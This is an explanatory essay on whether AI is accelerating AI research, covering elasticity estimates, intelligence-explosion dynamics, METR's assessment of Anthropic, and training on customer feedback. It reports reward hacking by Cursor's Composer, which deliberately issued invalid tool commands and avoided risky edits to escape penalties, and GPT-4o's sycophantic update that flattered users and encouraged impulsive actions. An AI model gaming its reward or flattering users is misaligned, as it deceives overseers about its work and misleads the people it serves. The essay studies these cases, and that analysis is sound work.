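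Whitfill and Wu estimate in two ways how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, and get opposite answers. Counting raw compute, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which means substitution is easy. But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead count how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could afford, the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because the price of compute fell, while the price of these large experiments rose faster than wages.

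Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption largely produces the second result, because the number of large experiments a company can run is research compute divided by training compute, and the assumption holds that ratio constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio also implies a much larger share of compute for final training runs than Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in 2024. The first result is fragile too, because a different way of calculating chip prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

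How fast returns diminish depends largely on how much a company can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Careful AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this saving disappears if the company uses the efficiency to build a more capable model and then has to run its experiments on models that capable. Researchers may learn very little about a model from experiments on one many generations older, such as GPT-3.

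Some evidence suggests that software progress depends on scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms made the first stage of training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times for models at the frontier. Some inventions apparently help only when a model is large. If research inputs triple every year, those rates imply an r of about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at the frontier. A company that stopped buying chips would no longer reach the larger scales at which new improvements become useful, so its r could fall just when it depended on software alone.

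But Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year for a target that is now very small, so progress at small scale isn't always slow. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing how much effort went into each.

Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. Total cost falls to 55% of its original level, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient, and even eliminating that process would only double efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect the largest early gains on tasks whose output a computer can easily check, such as making existing models run faster. A few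 months of rapid improvement on such tasks could look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

Better estimates of substitution would also show how much the software feedback loop depends on customers. The pessimistic result from Whitfill and Wu is evidence against a sudden explosion in a secret laboratory, but a slower one that depends on sales and investment would still be possible.

### Why the length of each round matters

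The growth equation implicitly assumes that every small improvement immediately helps with the next. But companies work in rounds. They have an idea, test it, train a model and only then get the benefit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper for Forethought, Toby Ord replaces the continuous equation with a series of these rounds, each with its own gain and generation time.

A runaway requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the gains must also add up without limit. If generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and keep halving, they all fit into 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months, the times still shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

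Both conditions must hold. With the second series, capability would still be finite at every date even if each round multiplied it by an enormous and rapidly growing factor. With the first series, adding the same small amount each round would be enough to reach infinity after 24 months. Ord concludes that runaway growth depends mainly on shortening the rounds, whereas most discussion focuses on how much each round achieves.

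In the standard equation, any r above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date, which leaves no room for the middle kind of growth, faster than exponential but always finite. Ord shows that a slightly different continuous equation does produce it:

dA/dt = A · log A

Here A is capability, and its percentage growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. This is a narrow special case among continuous equations, but it becomes the normal form of accelerating growth once rounds have a minimum length. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would be accelerating but capability would still be finite at every date.

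A minimum time between model generations would delay the large gains in the earlier table only modestly. At r = 2, the first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Suppose that training a new model always takes at least three months and that each model brings at most one doubling. From the fifth doubling on, growth is then exponential, with software improving 16-fold every year, and it no longer becomes infinite at month 41. The thousandfold improvement arrives after 49 months instead of 40.

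Ord expects something like this if AI takes over the research. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in one step after another, then settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds of research couldn't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit. Growth could be dangerous without following any unusual mathematics, because if AI only made everything happen ten times as fast, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

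Companies might also shorten training itself. Eth and Davidson imagine a first training run of two months, with each later run taking 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight. But a company that uses part of its efficiency gains to finish sooner has less left for improving the model. Runs could probably become several times shorter, but no known way of training, testing or installing a model could be made instantaneous.

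An explosion would be hard to detect early. The two conditions concern the whole future series of rounds, so a few measurements can't establish that a runaway has begun or rule one out. An r above 1 over some period is evidence of acceleration during that period. Ord suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which are at least easier to measure than intelligence.

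### Experiments, releases, data centres and factories

The feedback loops in a commercial AI company take very different amounts of time. A researcher can redesign the tools around a model and see the effect in seconds, while a small training experiment may take hours to weeks. A new leading model takes months. OpenAI released its flagship models of autumn 2026 about two months apart, but work on each began earlier, so the gap between releases can be shorter than the time it takes to develop a model.

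A large data centre usually takes a year or two to build, although xAI fitted out its first one in Memphis in about four months in 2024 by using an existing factory. TSMC began building its first Arizona chip factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Developing an entirely new way of printing chips can take decades.

The next table uses one rough generation time for each loop and shows how much each round would have to achieve for the loop to keep up a given pace by itself.

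| Loop | Generation time | Gain per round to double every year | Gain per round to double every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software experiment | 2 weeks | 3% | 11% |
| Training and releasing a model | 3 months | 19% | 2 times |
| Data centre | 18 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| Chip factory | 3½ years | 11 times | about 16,000 times |

An improvement of 11% every two weeks would be hard to achieve but is conceivable for a while. No company can finance data centres that each provide 64 times as much computing power as the last. If AI capability ever doubles every few months, most of the improvement will have to come from the software feedback loop, and the rest from the two chip loops.

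The delay remains even when projects overlap. A company can start a new data centre every month so that chips arrive continuously, but each centre is still based on what its backers believed when they approved it. Investors can shorten the wait for money by paying before the sales come in, but this doesn't shorten the time it takes to install transformers and cooling.

To learn from customers' use, a company also has to wait for results from outside, while its own staff can use a new coding agent immediately. Better tools for researchers are therefore the most likely of the four commercial routes to produce sudden acceleration.

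The slow loops can still have a large effect even if r is below 1. Suppose AI does all the research and the company keeps adding chips. Research effort then grows with both software and the number of chips, and according to the equation, software eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as the number of chips. At r = 0.5, the two grow at the same rate. At r = 0.7, software doubles more than twice each time the number of chips doubles.

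Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If a fully automated laboratory's own stock grew that fast and r were 0.7, its software would double every three months, about as often as a company can now train a new model. With a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would take longer than the last. With the growing stock, software growth would be exponential, but the doubling time would not shorten by itself, and the growth would last only as long as the company could keep buying chips at that rate.

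## How much AI products speed up AI research

The growth equation describes a laboratory where AI does all the research. No laboratory works that way yet, so for now the pace of research depends on how much AI speeds up the people doing it. Researchers have timed programmers, surveyed staff, counted code and tracked how quickly each new model improves on the last. Their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to a 52-fold speed-up, mostly because they measured different things.

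### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

The most careful experiment, from early 2025, is also the most out of date. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to a METR summary that the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown reproduces. The programmers had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and experts had forecast a reduction of 38–39%. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

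Programmers in METR's study chose which tasks to enter, and METR decided which of those could be done with AI. One programmer explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that some tasks were left out because they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, and large open-ended projects because they were too hard to describe. AI might have helped most with those tasks. The programmer also thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

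METR ran a second trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that newer models do seem to speed programmers up (METR, 2026). But the trial's method was becoming less reliable. Participants expected more from AI, so they withheld more of the tasks where they thought it would help (METR, 2026). Their pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound and that the trial is missing the most active users of AI, who matter most for this question.

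Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, AI was slowing down METR's first group of programmers while they believed it was speeding them up, so the survey's estimates may be too high as well.

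### From faster coding to faster research

Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on research, because researchers do other things too. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As with the cost of training, making half the work ten times as fast makes the whole only 1.8 times as fast.

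| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | no limit |

If people keep the last 5% of the work, that hardly matters while AI is only twice as fast as they are, but once AI is almost instantaneous, their 5% takes up nearly all the remaining time. Amdahl's law is therefore a reason to expect modest gains at present. It also makes those gains poor evidence about what happens when AI takes over the remaining tasks.

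The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, and at Anthropic it evidently hasn't. The company's engineers now add about eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. If each project needed a fixed amount of code, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double the amount of code they produced, even if coding took no time. So the engineers must be using far more code for each hour of other work, for example by trying several ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

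In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much the extra code might increase researchers' output. In the simplest formula, people keep spending the same share of their time on code and can partly substitute the extra code for other work. Output then rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which the amount of code increases and β is the share of time previously spent coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, a researcher gets 2.83 times as much done. Every standard formula METR tried gave a factor of more than 2.

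These calculations assume that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If a line of the new code is only half as useful, M falls to 4 and the formula gives 2.

A researcher who gets twice as much done also doesn't double the company's progress, since the extra experiments have to share the same chips. The 2026 figures get smaller as they move from single tasks towards the progress of a whole company:

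| What the figure measures | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed of a piece of training code after Claude Mythos Preview has improved it | 52 |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff feel they work, in informal polls | 12 |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer | 8 |
| Speed of work, in METR's survey | 3 |
| Value of work, in METR's survey | 1.4–2 |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, from all causes | about 2 |

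The first figure comes from a recurring Anthropic test. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 only tripled the speed of the same code in May 2025, so AI improved greatly on this one task in less than a year. The last figure, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

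Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. News reports tended to leave out the words "on well-specified tasks". For example, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from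 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the higher figure could be more accurate. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, so almost any recovery would look like acceleration.

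METR then estimated how much of the change came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other things had changed too, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the answer. If the overall speed-up were 1.4-fold instead of twofold, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

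The interviews suggest that AI speeds up research by letting researchers try many more ideas. They used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program. People are still doing the research, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help settle the dispute about returns to research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.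 It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which might have mattered here because moving compute towards capabilities is another way to improve them faster.

The redactions make the factor of two hard to rely on, but the finding that AI speeds up research is much more secure. METR's staff hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research doubted it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and asked for outsiders to interview the company's staff. METR has since interviewed them and found a smaller effect than they had reported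 but a larger one than Greenblatt expected.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had already told the public. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

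METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

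METR (2026) had already warned about this sort of problem in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and counting one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before that point. The later assessment, which found such a speed-up, appeared sixteen weeks after the July date that the August report covered, more than enough time for a company to train a new leading model.

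### OpenAI's agents and the cost of checking

OpenAI has published figures about its own research twice. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every day of human work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes this as three days of research output, but OpenAI wrote "effort", and an agent can spend a day on something useless.

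OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. But OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. It said people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August, and $2,400 worth by the time of the November post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). In August, researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth a day. So even at OpenAI, where procurement doesn't delay access, a few people direct large numbers of agents while most use them sparingly. Some of the speed-up may still come from ordinary staff learning to work like the heaviest users, but that source will eventually run out.

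The November post also estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these rates depend on what people trust agents with as well as on the agents' ability. If researchers delegated harder work in October than in March, agents improved more than the figures suggest.

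The time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to explain the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and the person does it from scratch whenever the agent fails. The checking times below are invented.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time with 15 minutes of checking | With an hour of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (all such tasks, March) | 2.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
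| 25% (code that serves models) | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 46% (all such tasks, October) | 1.9 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 0.9 hours | 1.6 hours |

If checking their work takes an hour, the March agents take more time than they save. Something similar may have happened to METR's programmers in 2025, who knew their own code so well that they could often write a change faster than they could correct the AI's. The October agents save time even with an hour of checking. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore make a tool start saving time quite suddenly, and it saves more if people can check its work in minutes. Udinmwen nonetheless quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

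### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all these measurements concern work that someone can specify and check. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tried to go beyond such work. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people, and it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

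Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at tasks with checkable answers but did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is a normal part of AI research, so the failed designs are direct evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI still need people for that work.

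Epoch AI found a similar pattern in public data. Progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. Developers have trained models heavily on work with checkable answers, so an index of benchmarks will tend to rise faster than models' ability to choose a research direction. METR's factor of two therefore probably overstates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at the work the company's researchers still do themselves.

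### Products and unreleased models

The commercial route requires that the tools speeding up AI research be ones companies sell or would have built for customers anyway. Coding agents mostly meet this condition. Anthropic's staff and customers both use Claude Code. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

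The models running inside those agents are often ahead of what customers can buy. The 52-fold result came from Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic's staff were rating its most capable internal model when they said they worked 12 times as fast. METR had to record when each model became available to most employees, because release dates would have missed earlier internal use. According to Mowshowitz, including the latest internal models raises the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

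An unreleased model is usually a company's next product, and testing it on the company's own engineers for a few months is normal practice for a software firm, so the speed-up isn't a secret project. However, Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If companies start building models mainly for their own researchers, sales will still pay for the work, but outsiders will learn much less from product releases about how fast it is going.

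Nobody has measured how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from released models and how much from unreleased ones. Respondents to METR's survey reported up to twice the value from AI tools, which suggests that useful gains don't require special access.

### A speed-up or a loop

One measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research can't show whether progress is feeding on itself. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast today. If the figure is still 1.7 after two more generations of models, progress will be faster than it was in 2024 but won't keep accelerating, and it may slow down again as ideas get harder to find. If the figure rises to 2.5 and then 4, better AI will be producing better AI at an increasing rate.

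Estimates from earlier in 2026 can't substitute for repeating the same measurement, because they used different methods. Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7 for October. The difference could reflect growth or just how the two organisations measured the speed-up.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That is evidence for a feedback loop, though Anthropic redacted the details. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on the automation of its research that Claude will lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That would require models to take over choosing experiments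 as quickly as they took over coding. The METR staff who rejected every test that a model designed have seen little sign of this so far.

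## Whether customers' use makes models more capable

The speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI come from each company's own staff using AI. Customers give models a much wider range of work than any laboratory does, so their use could contribute something different. If developers can use the results to build better models, each release will help improve the next one as well as pay for it. Patel's argument about pooled experience depends on developers being able to do this. Kurzweil's 1985 speech software also learned from its customers, in three-hour sessions, but each session only fitted the program to one person's voice.

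### From a reaction to a training signal

Developers can train on customers' sessions in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce a particular good answer, such as a draft that the user has corrected. In reinforcement learning, they give each answer a score, called a reward, and make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Both methods need some way to tell good work from bad, and customers provide evidence of very different quality:

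| What the customer leaves behind | What it measures | What a model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the customer liked the answer | Mostly tone and style |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Whether it looked useful at that moment | When to offer help, and what kind |
| Corrected draft | What the customer would have written | Whatever the customer knows and the model doesn't |
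| Finished task that a computer can check | Whether the work succeeded | New ability, including methods nobody demonstrated |

When people correct a model, it learns from what they know, so corrections are unlikely to make it far more capable than the people correcting it. Training on tasks whose answers can be checked does not have this limit. If a model solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts, training on that one success can make it more likely to succeed again, even if no customer could have solved the problem.

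The first two signals mostly train models to produce what customers like, and how much that differs from what is correct depends on who is judging. A programmer who rejects a suggestion has often spotted a real mistake, while somebody who asks a chatbot about a rash may not know whether the answer was right.

### Cursor's customers as a training set

The best-documented commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained in September 2025 how the company turns these key presses into a reward. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.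 If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, since it also takes account of the suggestion's size. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

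This kind of training works properly only with reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, trains on them and releases the next version. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. At over 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives more than 30 million in two hours. Reactions to last year's model are much less useful for this training, which limits the advantage a company can gain by accumulating data.

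Cursor reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. This made the product less distracting for programmers, but the figures are little evidence that the new model could write code the old one couldn't.

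In March 2026, Cursor announced that it was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, each round uses billions of tokens from customers' sessions to adjust all the model's weights (its internal numbers). Cursor then runs a set of automatic tests and releases the new version if it hasn't become worse. A round takes about five hours. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users, and reported these changes:

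- The agent's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.
- The delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These figures come from the company, which did not give error ranges or the number of rounds behind them. An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of ability than an accepted suggestion, because the programmer has had time to find faults in it. But the improvement is small, and the largest of the three gains is in speed.

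A five-hour round is hundreds of times shorter than the three months it takes to train a new leading model. If each round improved the model by even 0.1%, the gains would compound to a nearly sixfold improvement in a year. Cursor has published no gains on that scale. A fast loop can evidently run inside an ordinary product without causing an explosion if each round improves the model very little or the gains soon run out.

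The feedback loop will probably also slow down. Composer's users usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks in the background and hear from the user only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work. The model could therefore learn more from each round.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any session in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch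 with real customers than in simulations, because customers want their work done and will complain. However, customers can complain only about faults they can see.

### Five generations of puzzle solvers

Customers' use can also supply training data for the next model without any company collecting usage data directly. People tend to publish an AI's answer when it has worked, and developers later gather text from the web for training. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

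They simulated this process with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and 1,000 puzzles in each of three areas: restacking blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. In place of users, a program checked each plan, discarded the failures and kept the shortest solution to each puzzle. The researchers then trained the model on the solutions from every generation so far, and repeated the whole process five times.

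The number of solved puzzles rose by 196% for blocks, 401% for rovers and 196% for Sokoban. To see how much the selection mattered, Corrêa and colleagues also trained a series of models on all the outputs, right or wrong. These are the average numbers of block puzzles solved, out of 1,000:

| Generation | Trained on successes only | Trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 52 | 52 |
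| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 82 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

By the fifth generation, the selective version had trained on 356 examples and the other on 4,017. Choosing the right examples helped far more than having eleven times as many. This supports the idea that models can become more capable by learning from their use, provided that something reliably separates success from failure.

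The study tested models on the same puzzles used for training, so it doesn't cleanly measure performance on new ones. But memorisation can't fully explain the gains. The original model mostly found block plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The fifth generation also solved only 154 puzzles, although its training set contained solutions to 356.

An intelligence explosion depends more on whether gains grow or shrink from one round to the next than on their total size. The first round more than doubled the number of solved puzzles, and the next four together added about 40%. Corrêa and colleagues ran up to ten generations and found smaller gains after the fifth, but no sign of the deterioration that can occur when models train on their own unfiltered output. The set of puzzles was fixed, whereas customers bring harder problems as models improve, so commercial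 gains might last longer.

The paper also proves that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. In a standard method called REINFORCE, the average adjustment to the model's weights is proportional to

R × ∇ log π(attempt)

Here π(attempt) is the probability that the model produces a given attempt, the symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability, and R is the reward. If R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out of the average. What remains is exactly what a developer does by fine-tuning on successes alone. (Solutions from earlier generations need an extra weighting, but the result still holds.)

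So whoever selects the outputs sets a reward, even if nobody writes it down. In the experiment, the reward was for a correct plan, but on the web it is for whatever makes people keep or share an answer. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this hidden reward could work against a model's safety training and could be hard for the model's developers to understand or control.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

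OpenAI ran into a similar problem with a reward it had added deliberately. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

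OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

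The checks before release failed to catch the problem. Automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. Because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, using their approval to judge the result was unlikely to expose a fault in the training.

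Training a model on customers' approval doesn't necessarily make it more capable, because a model can often please people without solving their problem. For example, it can present a wrong diagnosis with a confident explanation and a compliment. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, and being agreeable is easier to learn than diagnosing correctly, which may require knowledge the model lacks. Ratings are still useful for finding faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but the rating doesn't include the right answer.

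### Polite customers and hard tasks

An experiment in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on customers' reactions. Kongsilp gave small language models 30 new tasks a day with simulated users, then trained them each night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. The study covers 127 runs, each simulating between two weeks and a year.

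Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model to read the users' reactions. In a simulated online shop, an early version mistook polite remarks from users who had given up for signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those that learned from the true outcomes, but they then got worse, and by day 60 they were no better than the models that judged themselves. The lessons they learned from were still accurate but had become too few.

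In a customer-service test, the users could see the conversation but couldn't check whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real customers often can't check the work either, for example when they ask for legal advice.

A simple calculation shows that harder tasks make this worse. Suppose, using invented percentages, that users thank a model for 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, and that the developer trains the model on every attempt that users thank it for.

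| Attempts that succeed | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 5% | 86% |

Approval is a bad guide at the edge of a model's ability, where any new ability has to come from, though it is a good guide to work the model already does well. Kongsilp's results fit this. Across 97 of the two-week runs in the online shop, those with a higher share of failures among the lessons tended to end with worse results (a rank correlation of −0.81). The models were tiny by commercial standards and the users were simulated, so the exact numbers won't carry over to ChatGPT, but a higher share of failures among the lessons would hurt larger models too.

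### Why developers still build their own tasks

AI developers also can't train on much of the most useful experience. Since 2023, OpenAI has excluded data that businesses send through its programming interface from training unless they opt in, and Anthropic's commercial terms exclude business data too. Individuals can opt out through a setting in ChatGPT, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. ChangeRadar's *Cursor* lists a team-wide privacy mode in Cursor's plan for teams, which lets an employer keep its code out of training. Developers therefore have freer access to casual use than to the skilled work inside companies that Patel wants models to learn from.

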